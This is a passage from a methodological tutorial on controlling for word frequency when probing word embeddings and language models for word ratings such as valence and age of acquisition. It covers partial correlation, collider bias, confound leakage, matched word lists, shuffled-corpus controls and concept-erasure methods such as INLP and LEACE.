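A *sensitivity analysis* repeats the calculation for a range of values of R, the reliability of the frequency norm. The corrected correlation reaches zero when R equals r(p, f) × r(f, y) / r(p, y), where p is the probe's output, y the rating and f the measured log frequency. This ratio shows how unreliable the norm would have to be for frequency to explain the whole result.

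The two invented probes from the previous section both scored .60, but they differ greatly on this test. For age of acquisition, the ratio is .531 / .60 = .89, so the partial correlation of .20 disappears if the norm's reliability is .89, which few researchers could rule out. For valence, the ratio is .09, and even a reliability of .5 lowers the partial correlation only from .58 to .56.

Westfall and Yarkoni used the same approach to test whether a trait called honesty-humility predicted drug use beyond five other traits. It did so only if the questionnaires had a reliability of at least .78, but their estimated reliability averaged .74. The formula assumes random errors, so it is only a rough guide for a proxy such as SUBTLEX-US.

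### Curves and interactions

Correcting for word frequency with the wrong functional form can leave some of its effect in place, even if the frequency norm is perfect. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) explains that no linear classifier can detect a variable once its covariance with the vectors is zero. A correction that only removes this covariance can leave a curved relationship between frequency and the vectors.

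Suppose a probe's output and the ratings are both high for very rare and very common words and low for those in between. Suppose also that each correlates at .4 with the square of standardised log frequency and at zero with log frequency itself. A linear control for log frequency then removes nothing, and the output and the ratings still correlate at .4 × .4 = .16 even if they have no other connection.

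Interactions can have the same result. If log frequency correlates with both the output and the ratings at .4 among nouns and −.4 among verbs, and the groups are equally large, its overall correlation with each is zero. Controlling for frequency again does nothing, even though frequency produces a correlation of .16 between the output and the ratings within each group.

*Spectrally Deconfounded Gradient Boosting* (2026) simulated this kind of confounding. A linear correction had no effect when the confounding had no linear part, even though a method that fits curves could often predict the confounding signal from the data much better than linear regression could. The correction still helped when the relationship was partly linear, which is probably the usual case for word frequency.

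*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) tested whether concept-removal methods leave similar traces in neural networks' vectors. A linear probe fitted to all the data found little of the removed concept, but separate linear probes for each class in the task often found more, especially in a dataset of short biographies. A small neural network could also recover some of the concept. A study that removes frequency from word vectors could run the same two checks by fitting a separate linear frequency probe to each part of speech and a small neural network to all the words.

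Many valence probes classify words as pleasant or unpleasant with logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum through an S-shaped curve to get a probability. *Generalizing Orthogonalization for Models with Non-Linearities* (2024) points out that the usual linear correction does not guarantee that these probabilities are free of the unwanted variable, and proposes a correction for the predictions.

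To check whether an existing analysis missed a curved effect of frequency, the researcher can sort the words into ten groups by log frequency and calculate the average residual of the output and of the ratings in each group. All the averages should be close to zero, both overall and within each part of speech. If they are not, splines or product terms usually solve the problem. Product terms can matter for words because the effect of valence can depend on frequency. In the reading experiments described earlier, Kuperman and colleagues found that valence affected recognition more among rare words than among common ones.

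### Controlling for too much

Better measurement and more flexible curves make a control more thorough, but a thorough control can remove part of the feature under study. Whether it does depends on what causes what. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, use diagrams in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first may directly affect the second. A third variable can occupy three basic positions:

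- A *confounder* affects both of the other variables, so arrows lead from it to each of them. Controlling for it removes a misleading link.
- A *mediator* lies on the path from one variable to the other. Controlling for it blocks that part of the effect.
- A *collider* is affected by both variables, so both arrows lead into it. It creates no link between them unless the researcher controls for it, in which case a misleading link appears.

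Frequency is a confounder if people rate a word as more pleasant because they hear it often, and the model's vector for the word also depends on how often the word appears in training. The vector and the rating are then related even if the model has learned nothing about pleasantness, so controlling for frequency is the right remedy.

If people talk more about pleasant things, frequency is a mediator, because a word's pleasantness makes it more common and its vector reflects how common it is. Controlling for frequency then removes a real effect of pleasantness on the vector, an error that Cinelli and colleagues call *overcontrol bias*. *Thinking Clearly About Correlations and Causation* advises against controlling for mediators or colliders.

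That advice applies to the *total effect*, which includes every path from pleasantness to the vector. Cinelli and colleagues note that controlling for a mediator can be appropriate when estimating the *direct effect*, which leaves out the path through the mediator. The direct effect is usually what matters in a probing study. If pleasantness affected the vectors only by making words more common, the model could not distinguish a pleasant word from an equally common unpleasant one, and few people would say it represented valence.

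#### Frequency as a collider

Controlling for frequency can also create a link between unrelated properties of words. *War* and *death* are common despite being unpleasant, because the events they name matter to people. Among equally common words, the unpleasant ones will therefore tend to name more important things, even if importance and pleasantness are unrelated in the vocabulary as a whole.

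Suppose that pleasantness correlates with log frequency at .18, importance correlates with it at .6, and the two do not correlate with each other. After controlling for log frequency, their correlation is

(0 − .18 × .6) / √[(1 − .18²) × (1 − .6²)] = −.14

After the correction, a probe that detects only importance can weakly predict valence by scoring important words as unpleasant, which it could not do before.

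Cinelli and colleagues describe a medical example. Babies of smokers die more often than babies of non-smokers, but among babies with low birth weight the pattern reverses. A plausible explanation is that low birth weight has other causes, such as malnutrition or birth defects, which may be more dangerous than smoking. These are more likely to be the cause when the mother of a low-weight baby doesn't smoke.

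Frequency probably occupies several of these positions at once, since it affects the vectors directly and also depends on a word's pleasantness, importance and subject matter. Cinelli and colleagues describe one diagram of this type as "damned if you do, damned if you don't", because controlling for the variable blocks one misleading path and opens another. Nobody can determine which analysis is less biased without further assumptions, so they recommend setting plausible limits on the strength of the unknown effects. For valence, the weak link to frequency already provides such a limit, and the −.14 above required a strong assumption about importance.

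#### Familiarity and age of acquisition as covariates

Adding more word ratings as covariates increases the risk of over-control. *How are affective word ratings related to lexicosemantic properties?* (2014) collected ratings of 300 words from 82 English speakers and found that valence and arousal correlated with the other properties it measured, which included familiarity, age of acquisition and imageability. Controlling for one of these properties therefore also removes some variation in emotion.

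Controlling for familiarity can correct a valence estimate or remove real signal, depending on which variable causes the other. *Decoding the essence of two-character Chinese words* reports that two studies found higher valence for more familiar words, which fits the idea that people come to like what they meet often. If that is the whole explanation, familiarity is a confounder. But people may also judge a word to be familiar partly because it is pleasant. Familiarity is then an effect of valence, and controlling for it removes some of the valence signal. The same paper cites a study whose results for highly negative words do not fit the exposure explanation, so the direction of cause remains uncertain.

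Controlling for age of acquisition or familiarity can remove only a little of the variation in valence. By Warriner and colleagues' correlations, valence shares about 5% of its variation with age of acquisition and about 4% with familiarity. Statistical control can remove much more when the target is itself a measure of experience with words. Rated familiarity correlates at .773 with SUBTLEX-US frequency, so controlling for frequency leaves only 40% of the variation in familiarity, and some of that is noise.

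Each set of covariates answers a different question:

| Covariates | Question about a valence probe |
|---|---|
| None | Can the vectors predict valence by any route, including frequency? |
| Frequency | Can they separate pleasant from unpleasant words that are equally common? |
| Frequency and age of acquisition | Can they do so among equally common words that people learned at the same age? |
| Frequency and rated familiarity | Can they do so among equally common words that feel equally familiar? |

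Adding covariates does not always test the same claim more strictly. According to *Statistical Control Requires Causal Justification*, inappropriate control variables can leave an estimate more biased than no control at all. Researchers should explain why they expect each covariate to be a cause of the feature and not an effect of it. When the direction is unclear, they can report the result with and without that covariate.

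### Confound leakage in flexible probes

Residualising the vectors can even add information about frequency that a flexible probe can use. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) describe this problem in *Confound-leakage*. It is easiest to see with a binary feature.

Suppose that a feature with values 0 and 1 averages .50 among common words and .52 among rare ones, so it reveals almost nothing about frequency. Residualising it on this two-way split subtracts each group's average, leaving common words at −.50 or .50 and rare words at −.52 or .48. Both groups now average zero, so a linear probe cannot separate them. But a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of cut-offs, can identify every word's group without error. If the ratings differ between common and rare words, the tree can use the group to predict the ratings.

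Hamdan and colleagues tested an extreme case of the problem by using the target itself as the confound. They predicted whether a bank's customers would open a savings deposit. On a scale where .5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a decision tree scored .75 with the original features and .98 after they residualised them. Residualising should have made the task harder. The typical feature had barely changed, correlating at .99 with its original version. They also shuffled each feature so that it contained no real information, and residualising these shuffled features raised the score from .48 to .99.

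Residualising against the target improved the scores of decision trees on eight of ten datasets, and those of random forests (collections of decision trees) and small neural networks on seven each. The scores of logistic regression, a linear method, fell, as they should have. More realistic confounds, which correlated with the target at between .2 and .8, led to possible leakage in five of the ten datasets.

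In a 2022 preprint of the study, Hamdan and colleagues also tried to identify attention deficit hyperactivity disorder from 6,016 features of speech recorded from 126 people. Removing the effects of age, sex, education and depression raised the score from .71 to .86. Removing the effect of depression alone raised it to .91, and shuffled features still scored .84 after the same treatment. Depression correlated with the diagnosis at .61, about as strongly as age of acquisition correlates with log frequency.

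This form of leakage doesn't affect linear probes, so most studies of word ratings are not at risk. The risk arises when researchers train a neural network or a random forest on residualised vectors. It would be greatest with sparse features, most of which are exactly zero for any one word. Residualising replaces each zero with the negative of the value the regression predicts from frequency, so a flexible probe could recover the word's frequency exactly.

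The main warning sign is a score that rises after residualising. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* found slightly better predictions after removing age, sex and education, and concluded that information about them had leaked. A rise doesn't prove leakage, because removing a confound can also remove noise that was hiding a real signal.

Shuffling each feature before residualising helps distinguish the two explanations, since shuffled features should never beat chance. But this test can miss leakage that depends on how a feature and the confound vary together. In one simulation, shuffling exposed the leakage only when it was done within each level of the confound. Researchers who need a flexible probe can avoid residualised inputs by training on the original vectors and adjusting the predictions, as Dinga and colleagues recommend.

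### Which words have ratings

Norms include only words that enough people know, so some control takes place before any analysis. A word may be well known because it is common, or because it is vivid, emotional or learned in childhood. Being well known is therefore a collider, and studying only well-known words has the same effect as controlling for it.

Suppose that frequency and vividness are normally distributed, unrelated in the full vocabulary, and contribute equally to how well people know a word. If the norms include only the better-known half of the words, frequency and vividness will correlate at −.47 in the norms. If they include the best-known 80%, the correlation will still be −.26. The rare words in the norms are disproportionately vivid because rare words that aren't vivid are usually too little known to be included. A probe could then predict vividness from rarity, although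 the two are unrelated in the full vocabulary.

Historians face a similar difficulty with records of men's heights in nineteenth-century Britain and the United States. The records show men getting shorter while childhood nutrition was improving. Cinelli and colleagues suggest this may be partly because many records come from soldiers and prisoners, and both height and living conditions may affect who joins the army or goes to prison.

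Controlling for frequency can remove selection bias when a property affects a word's chance of inclusion only by making the word more common. It does not remove the bias if emotional words are better known than neutral words of the same frequency, because emotion then affects inclusion independently of frequency.

Researchers can check for selection bias by repeating the analysis with a higher minimum for how many people know each word. If the partial correlation changes steadily as the minimum rises, the words missing from the norms would probably change it too. Researchers can also give more weight to rated words that resemble unrated ones in frequency and length. Neither method can account for a type of word that has no ratings, so the conclusion should apply only to words that most people know.

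### Whether to remove frequency at all

A more basic objection to all these corrections is that a word's frequency may partly reflect its meaning. *Language statistics as a window into mental representations* compared the frequencies of 25 words for body parts in 30 languages from many families and found generally very high correlations between languages. Unrelated languages rarely share words, so the similarity suggests that what a word names strongly affects how often people use it.

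Frequency is also related to how general a word's meaning is. In *Unzipping Zipf's law*, Lestrade (2017) reproduced the typical distribution of word frequencies with a computer model in which grammatical classes differ in size and a word has to be specific enough to distinguish things but general enough to reuse. Neither assumption was sufficient alone. Common words also tend to have more meanings. According to *Zipf's laws of meaning in Catalan*, the number of meanings rises roughly with the square root of frequency, so a word four times as common has about twice as many.

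One objection to controlling for frequency is that it is legitimate evidence about meaning for a model to use. Language models learn about words from how people use them, including how often. Removing frequency also leaves a target, such as "valence compared with equally common words", that nobody rated and that may not correspond to anything in human psychology.

The argument for removing frequency is that it is a single number, so it cannot represent valence, concreteness and age of acquisition separately. Probes for all three that relied on frequency alone would rank words in the same order, or in reverse for some features. A model that supported only such probes would contain information related to pleasantness, but it could not distinguish pleasantness from anything else that makes words common. This is true even if meaning causes frequency.

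The argument for removing the effect of word frequency is stronger when the claim is that a model represents a particular feature. The uncorrected score is more relevant to a practical question, such as whether the vectors can fill in missing ratings, because the source of the accuracy does not matter there. Reporting both scores lets readers judge either claim.

Controlling for frequency makes little difference for valence, and it would make even less if *Positivity of the English Language* is right that positivity hardly depends on frequency. It matters far more for age of acquisition. Children probably learn many words early because they hear them often, so removing frequency also removes one of the main reasons that words differ in age of acquisition. A low partial correlation with age of acquisition shows that the probe finds little beyond frequency, but not that frequency is irrelevant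 to when people learn words.

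## Controlling frequency through word lists, corpora and interventions

Researchers can rely less on regression by comparing equally common words, retraining the vectors on shuffled text, or deleting frequency information from the vectors. The first two methods don't require assumptions about the shape of the relationship between frequency and ratings. However, none of the three shows whether frequency is the right thing to control for, and neither does partial correlation.

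### Matched word lists

In a matched list, each pleasant word has an unpleasant partner that is about equally common. A researcher could build one for a valence probe as follows:

1. Take words with a valence above 7 as pleasant and below 3 as unpleasant.
2. Pair words of the same part of speech whose lengths differ by at most one letter and whose Zipf values differ by at most 0.1, which is a factor of about 1.26 in frequency.
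3. Use each word once, and drop words that have no partner.
4. Keep both members of a pair in the same fold, so that the training and test sets are both balanced.

The frequencies in this small example are illustrative.

| Pleasant word | Zipf | Unpleasant word | Zipf | Part of speech | Letters in each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *kitten* | 3.9 | *coffin* | 4.0 | noun | 6 |
| *banquet* | 3.6 | *cruelty* | 3.5 | noun | 7 |
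| *sunrise* | 3.8 | *slavery* | 3.7 | noun | 7 |
| *cheerful* | 3.5 | *wretched* | 3.5 | adjective | 8 |

A balance check divides the difference between the two average frequencies by the typical standard deviation within a group:

d = (pleasant mean − unpleasant mean) / standard deviation

Here the mean log frequencies are 3.70 and 3.675 and the standard deviation is .21, so d is .12. If log frequency is normally distributed and equally spread in both groups, a classifier that uses only frequency is right Φ(d/2) of the time, or 52%. Before matching, d between the top and bottom tenths of words by valence is about .65, which gives the 63% calculated earlier.

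A significance test is a poor substitute for this check because it can miss a large imbalance when the lists are small. With 20 words in each group, a difference of .64 would not be significant at the usual 5% level, even though it is almost as large as the difference before matching.

Word groups with the same average frequency can still be unbalanced, since one could consist of moderately common words and the other of very common and very rare ones. A baseline that uses only frequency and can fit a curve would reveal this when trained on the finished list. If the groups are balanced, its accuracy should be close to chance. Researchers should also check the balance on a second frequency measure not used for matching because, as Zevin and Seidenberg warned, matching on noisy counts tends to select words whose counts are wrong in opposite directions.

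Matching words by frequency can discard most of the data. Only about 100 of the nearly 14,000 words in the main valence norms have a valence below 2, so a study of words this unpleasant could have at most about 100 pairs. The words that remain are also unrepresentative, because a very common pleasant word is more likely to lack a match than a moderately common one, so the result applies to the kinds of words that have matches. Researchers should settle the list before they see any probe results, so that they cannot keep adjusting it until the score looks right.

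### Frequency bands

Matching words by frequency works best for comparing two groups. For a continuous rating, the researcher can sort the words into narrow frequency bands and correlate the probe's predictions with the ratings within each band.

Suppose that log10 frequency has a standard deviation of 1 and each band is .5 wide, so the most common words in a band are about three times as common as the rarest. If the words are spread evenly across the band, the standard deviation inside it is .5/√12, or about .14. A probe that detected only frequency could then reach a correlation of about .11 with age of acquisition within a band, compared with .59 across all words. For valence, the limit falls from .18 to .03.

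Frequency bands for the most common words contain few words. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2022) sorted about 222,000 words from Wikipedia into frequency bands, most of them half a power of ten wide. The band from 100 to 316 occurrences held 116,340 words, but only 117 words occurred more than a million times, which is too few for a probe with thousands of weights to learn much from.

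A practical solution is to train one probe on words of all frequencies and score it separately in each frequency band. The probe may have learned to use frequency, but doing so can barely raise its score among words that are almost equally common.

A more demanding test trains the probe in one band and tests it in another. Frequency barely varies within a narrow band of rare words, so the probe has little opportunity to learn it. If its predictions still correlate with the ratings of common words, the vectors must represent valence similarly at both frequencies. Correlation is a better score than R² for this test because a probe trained on rare words may predict values that are consistently too high or too low for common words, which can make R² negative even if the predictions rank the words correctly.

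A poor score across frequency bands is harder to interpret. Common and rare words can occupy different regions of the vector space, so the model may represent valence differently in each group. The probe would then fail to transfer even if it did not rely on frequency.

### Words that pit frequency against the feature

A probe that relies on frequency should do badly on rare pleasant words and common unpleasant words. A classifier that called every common word pleasant and every rare word unpleasant would get all of these wrong. If the researcher splits valence and log frequency at their medians, the earlier calculations imply that about 44% of words go against the overall trend, or 1,760 in a set of 4,000. For age of acquisition, the figure is about 30%, or 1,200 words.

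Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, propose a *spuriousness score* based on such cases:

spuriousness = |1 − A / A*|

A is the classifier's accuracy on the conflicting cases, and A* is the accuracy of a "clean" classifier that does not use the confound. Training only on cases with the same value of the confound, such as words from a single frequency band, approximates a clean classifier. If an ordinary valence probe classifies 60% of conflicting words correctly and the clean one 75%, the score is .20.

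Kumar and colleagues checked this measure on artificial sentences, where they could add or remove the confound and observe how the classifier's predictions changed. The measure correlated at .83 with the observed change. For words, both probes should have the same number of training examples, since a clean probe trained on less data may be worse for that reason alone.

The test's choice of words is a weakness. Common unpleasant words such as *war* and *death* name important events, while rare pleasant words may be literary or old-fashioned. A low score on conflicting words could reflect these differences instead of frequency, so the test is worth repeating within one part of speech or subject area.

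### Shuffling the text: gender-bias scores

Researchers can shuffle the training text to test whether the method for building the vectors has itself created a link between frequency and meaning. They cannot test this with word lists. Unlike shuffling the labels, which leaves the vectors unchanged, shuffling the text before training destroys the associations between words but preserves how often each word occurs.

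Valentini and colleagues used it to examine a common measure of gender stereotypes in text:

bias(x) = average similarity of x to female words − average similarity of x to male words

The similarities are cosines between word vectors. The female words include *she*, *woman* and *daughter*, and the male words include *he*, *man* and *son*. A valence score based on similarity to pleasant and unpleasant reference words would have the same form.

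In published GloVe vectors, this gender bias score closely followed word frequency. The 3,000 or so most common words were male-biased on average, while less common words were female-biased. The pattern could reflect the text, if common words do appear in more masculine contexts, or it could come from the vectors themselves.

Valentini and colleagues trained word vectors on a Wikipedia corpus of 1.7 billion words, using GloVe and skip-gram, a version of word2vec. They then shuffled all the words in five copies of the corpus, trained vectors on each copy, and averaged each word's five gender bias scores. No word had a meaningful association with either gender in the shuffled copies, so an unbiased measure should have shown no relationship between these scores and word frequency.

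The scores still tracked frequency, which real associations in the text could not have caused. With both methods, the average male bias grew as words became more common. Among words with about 10,000 or more occurrences, this bias was large relative to the variation between words. GloVe gave rare words a female bias on average, while skip-gram gave them a slight male bias.

For comparison, they used a measure that counts co-occurrences directly:

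bias(x) = log [P(x | female words) / P(x | male words)]

P(x | female words) is the probability of finding x within ten words of a female word, and P(x | male words) is the same for male words. In shuffled text, both probabilities should equal the overall frequency of x, so their ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0 however common x is. The measured scores had a small male bias at all frequencies but no clear trend with frequency. The co-occurrence measure is noisy for rare words and misses similarities between words that do not occur together, such as many synonyms.

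This is probably because the male reference words are more common than the female ones. *He* occurs 11.8 million times in the corpus and *she* 3.5 million times. If common words tend to have similar vectors regardless of meaning, a common word will look more similar to *he* than to *she*.

Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, tested this by randomly deleting sentences that contained *he* until its count fell to a million, 100,000 and 10,000, while *she* stayed above three million. Like the pseudoword experiments described earlier, this changed a word's frequency without systematically changing its contexts. In GloVe, common words moved towards the more common pronoun and rare words towards the less common one. Once *he* was rare enough, *war* and *battle* appeared more female than *hostess*.

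They also trained vectors on shuffled text using 78 combinations of methods and settings, and similarity depended on frequency in every one. They recommend choosing two groups of reference words with similar average frequencies, but acknowledge this is difficult when each group contains several words.

A researcher can apply the same control to a valence probe by training the vectors on shuffled text and fitting the probe to the usual ratings. Any success on held-out words must then come from frequency, or from spelling if the model splits words into pieces. This is feasible for static vectors, since Valentini and colleagues' GloVe training took about 30 minutes per pass on a desktop computer, or roughly two days for 100 passes. Retraining a large language model is too expensive for most studies, but researchers could train a small model of the same type.

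### Shuffling the text: laws of semantic change

Shuffled text also undercut claims about how words change meaning. Researchers measure such changes by training separate vectors on texts from different decades and calculating the cosine distance between a word's vectors. *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change* (2016) used this method to propose two laws. The *law of conformity* holds that common words change more slowly than rare ones, and the *law of innovation* holds that, after controlling for frequency, words with more senses change faster.

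Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall (2017), in *Outta Control*, tested these laws on English fiction from 1900 to 1999. They sampled 10 million five-word sequences from each year and grouped them by decade. They also created two controls in which no meaning could have changed. For one, they shuffled the sequences between decades, so that every "decade" contained text from the whole century. For the other, they drew 30 samples from 1999 alone.

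The study compared three kinds of vectors. The simplest contained raw counts of how often words occur together. The second used PPMI, a co-occurrence measure that adjusts for how common each word is. The third kind was made by compressing the PPMI vectors to 300 numbers each, as many studies do.

| Vectors | Correlation of apparent change with frequency, samples from 1999 | Variation in change explained by frequency, real decades | Same, shuffled decades |
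|---|---|---|---|
| Raw counts | −.915 | – | – |
| PPMI | −.295 | 8% | 0% |
| Compressed PPMI | −.793 | 67% | 56% |

With compressed vectors, rare words seemed to change much more than common ones even within a single year. The overall correlation between frequency and apparent change was −.748 across real decades and −.747 across shuffled ones.

Sampling noise explains much of this. Dubossarsky and colleagues proved that when two unit-length vectors for the same word come from independent samples, the expected cosine distance between them is the sum of the variances of their entries. The expected distance is therefore above zero even if the word's meaning has not changed. Rare words have fewer occurrences to average over, so their vectors tend to be noisier and the distances larger. Compressing the vectors made this worse because it distorted those of rare words more.

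Some evidence for the laws remained. Frequency explained 11 percentage points more variation in the real decades than in the shuffled ones. Frequency and number of senses together explained 68% of the variation in the real decades and 60% in the shuffled ones, but the number of senses added little to frequency alone. A third law, which Dubossarsky had helped to propose in 2015, holds that words for more typical members of a category change less. For example, *robin* should change less than *parrot* because a robin is a more typical bird. The model for this law explained 65% of the variation in the real decades and 60% in the shuffled ones. Dubossarsky and colleagues concluded that frequency probably affects semantic change, but much less than earlier studies had claimed.

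*Word Embeddings* (2020) disputes how small the remaining effect is. It reports that averaging several aligned sets of vectors reduces their instability and makes the real corpus clearly different from the shuffled control. The two findings are compatible, since noise can hide a real effect as well as create a false one. *A Wind of Change* (2019) combined shuffling with a second control, limiting each word to about 50 sampled occurrences per corpus. In one dataset, this weakened a correlation that frequency seemed to have caused.

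Compressing PPMI vectors is a routine step, but it can bring back a frequency effect that PPMI had almost removed. In a probing study, a control therefore has to go through every processing step of the main analysis.

### Erasing frequency from the vectors

*Concept erasure* edits a trained model's vectors, without retraining the model, so that a linear probe can no longer predict a chosen variable, such as log frequency.

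One method is *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced to remove gender from word vectors. They designed it for categories but note that it extends easily to regression. For log frequency, it works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe to predict log frequency, and call its weights w.
2. Remove each vector's component in the direction of w: x′ = x − [(w · x) / (w · w)] w.
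3. Train a new probe on the changed vectors and repeat, until no linear probe does better than guessing the mean.

Least-squares concept erasure, from *LEACE* (2023), needs only one step. For a single variable such as log frequency, its formula simplifies to

x′ = x − [Cov(x, f̂) / Var(f̂)] f̂

Here f̂ is the log frequency that an ordinary linear regression predicts from the vector, minus its mean. LEACE subtracts from each dimension of the vector whatever f̂ can predict linearly. This resembles residualisation, but it uses the predicted frequency instead of the actual count, so once fitted, LEACE can be applied to words whose frequency is unknown.

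LEACE guarantees that no linear regression on the edited vectors can predict log frequency better than guessing its mean. Of all linear edits that achieve this, it changes the vectors least on average. INLP often removes many more dimensions. To erase 18 part-of-speech categories from BERT, INLP removed 360 dimensions in 20 rounds and still left some part-of-speech information, while LEACE removed 17 dimensions. LEACE needs to remove only one dimension to erase log frequency alone.

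The choice of erasure method can change a study's conclusions. When the LEACE paper erased part of speech from one BERT layer at a time, the model's word predictions worsened most at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE. INLP removes so many dimensions that its effect is hard to attribute to part of speech.

#### What the guarantee leaves out

LEACE's guarantee covers only the words used to fit the eraser. *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space* (2026) used LEACE to remove information about a sentence's language. A classifier became much worse at identifying the languages in the fitting data, but its accuracy stayed at almost 100% for languages outside that data. Similarly, an eraser fitted on everyday words may leave the frequency of technical words easy to predict.

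The number of words used to fit the eraser also matters. If there are fewer words than dimensions in the vectors, the regression can match the frequencies exactly by relying on chance patterns, and the eraser then removes little of the real frequency information from new words. Fitting an eraser for frequency requires only word counts, so a researcher can use tens of thousands of unrated words and reserve the rated ones for the valence probe.

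Linear erasure also leaves nonlinear information in the vectors. After 35 rounds of INLP on GloVe vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. The LEACE paper conjectures that no practical method can protect against every nonlinear probe without damaging the vectors, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail.

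A linear valence probe can't use most of this leftover information, but it could still use the curved effect of frequency described earlier. LEACE can erase several variables together, so researchers can erase the square of log frequency along with log frequency itself. They should then run linear and nonlinear frequency probes on held-out words before testing valence again.

#### Two controls for erasure

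Deleting any information may lower a probe's valence score, so a lower score after erasing frequency does not by itself show that the probe relied on frequency. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) used two controls to examine this problem in BERT. They removed information about each word's grammatical role and measured how well the model could still predict words.

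The first control was to remove the same number of random directions. The original accuracy was 94.1%. LEACE reduced it to 86.8%, while random removal left it at 93.7%, so the loss was specific to grammar. INLP reduced it to 8.7%, but removing as many random directions reduced it to 4.7%, so the INLP result is not evidence of an effect specific to grammar. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) likewise found that later rounds of INLP had much the same effect as random projections.

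The second control restores the erased information. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues gave the model the correct grammatical labels, accuracy recovered to 96.6% after LEACE but only 87.1% after INLP, which had also destroyed other information. In a frequency study, the researcher would add log frequency to the erased vectors. If the valence score returns to its original level, the lost information was probably frequency.

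### Erasure and correlated features

LEACE does little harm to information unrelated to what it removes. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) found that erasing grammatical information only slightly reduced a probe's ability to translate individual words. Erasure also seems to work well for variables that dominate the vectors, as frequency often does. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) used LEACE to remove information about documents' source or language from their vectors, and found the largest improvements when the unwanted variable lay along a dominant direction.

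Erasing a variable that correlates with the target is harder. Kumar and colleagues proved that a classifier trained to detect a concept can also use correlated features, even when the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. INLP then deletes part of those correlated features. A frequency probe may give some weight to a valence direction because pleasant words are more common, so removing the probe's direction would remove some valence.

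To measure the damage, they started with classifiers that did not use the unwanted concept, so removing it should have made no difference. In one task, the classifier judged whether one sentence contradicts another, and the unwanted concept was the presence of words such as *never* and *nobody*. INLP eventually reduced this classifier to guessing at every nonzero correlation they tested. On two sets of tweets, accuracy fell below 60% whenever the two labels were correlated.

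Stopping early did not solve the problem. In tests on artificial sentences, a few rounds of INLP mixed the two kinds of features and made the classifier *more* dependent on the concept. A researcher who sees a valence probe fail after INLP could therefore wrongly conclude that the probe had relied on frequency.

Some loss is unavoidable with any method. If a probe's output has no correlation with log frequency, its correlation with the ratings cannot exceed √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the ratings and log frequency. This limit is .98 for valence and .81 for age of acquisition. If a valence probe loses much more than 2% of its score, either it relied heavily on frequency before or it has lost something other than the linear overlap between valence and frequency.

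#### Recent methods

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* presents SPLICE, a recent method that removes a concept while exactly preserving the covariance between the vectors and the target feature. In tests on short biographies and toxic comments, its advantage over LEACE grew as the target and the unwanted concept became more correlated.

However, the paper also proves that a linear probe retrained without a penalty on its weights makes the same predictions after SPLICE as after LEACE. Both methods remove the same information, and SPLICE only arranges the rest differently. The arrangement matters for ridge regression, which penalizes the weights, so it could affect most valence probes. SPLICE also needs the valence ratings, which must come only from the training words. If the vectors carry valence only through frequency, their covariances with valence and with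 frequency point in the same direction, and no projection can remove the frequency covariance while keeping the valence covariance.

He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that if a target and an unwanted variable are associated, an eraser cannot remove the unwanted variable both overall and within each target class while keeping any linear information about the target. The proof concerns variables with two values, but valence and frequency illustrate the reason. Suppose a valence direction survives erasure. Pleasant words score higher on it and are also more common than unpleasant ones, so the difference between the two groups links higher scores to higher frequency. For the overall link to be zero, the link within the groups must be negative, meaning that among equally pleasant words, rarer ones score higher.

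He and colleagues found such leftovers in practice. In chest X-rays, they erased information about whether a patient had a chest tube, which is strongly associated with a collapsed lung. The tube remained detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, even though a test on all patients suggested the erasure had worked. In photographs of faces, the leftover also became more important as the association between attributes grew stronger. They propose a version of LEACE that removes the unwanted variable within each target class. This version recovered most of the accuracy that ordinary LEACE had lost on the diagnosis.

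For word ratings, ordinary LEACE removes everything that frequency can predict linearly, including its overlap with valence, so it suits testing whether valence can be read without frequency. The within-class version keeps that overlap, so a valence probe's output can still correlate with frequency because valence itself does. This version is better for keeping the vectors useful than for testing how much of a score comes from frequency.

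### Choosing a control

| Available resources | Suitable control | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions from an existing probe | Scores within frequency bands and on conflicting words | The probe's success does not depend mainly on frequency |
| Vectors and a few hundred well-matched pairs | Matched lists | The vectors separate pleasant and unpleasant words that are equally common |
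| Vectors for several thousand rated words | Training in one band and testing in another | The vectors represent valence similarly in common and rare words |
| Vectors and counts for tens of thousands of words | LEACE, followed by new probes | Valence is readable without linear frequency information |
| Enough computing power to train static vectors or a small model | Shuffled text | The method does not itself create a link with frequency |

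For valence, scores within frequency bands are usually enough, because frequency can explain little of the variation in the ratings. A claim about age of acquisition needs at least two controls with different weaknesses, such as a matched word list and LEACE. The matched list uses few words, while LEACE uses many but leaves nonlinear information about frequency in place.

Showing that a model *uses* valence requires changing its vectors while it runs. A researcher can remove the frequency component from the valence direction, shift the vectors along what remains, and compare the effect with that of an equal-sized shift along the frequency direction. If both shifts change the output in the same way, frequency remains a plausible explanation.

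## Applying the checks to published results

Auditing a study for word frequency means checking what the researchers claim, which words they used, what they controlled for, how much of the result frequency could explain, and what remains. In recent studies, frequency accounts for a substantial part of a reported link between abstract phrases and men, but it can explain very little of the strong valence correlations in work on emotion vectors, even where the researchers report no control for it.

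### Abstract words and male associations

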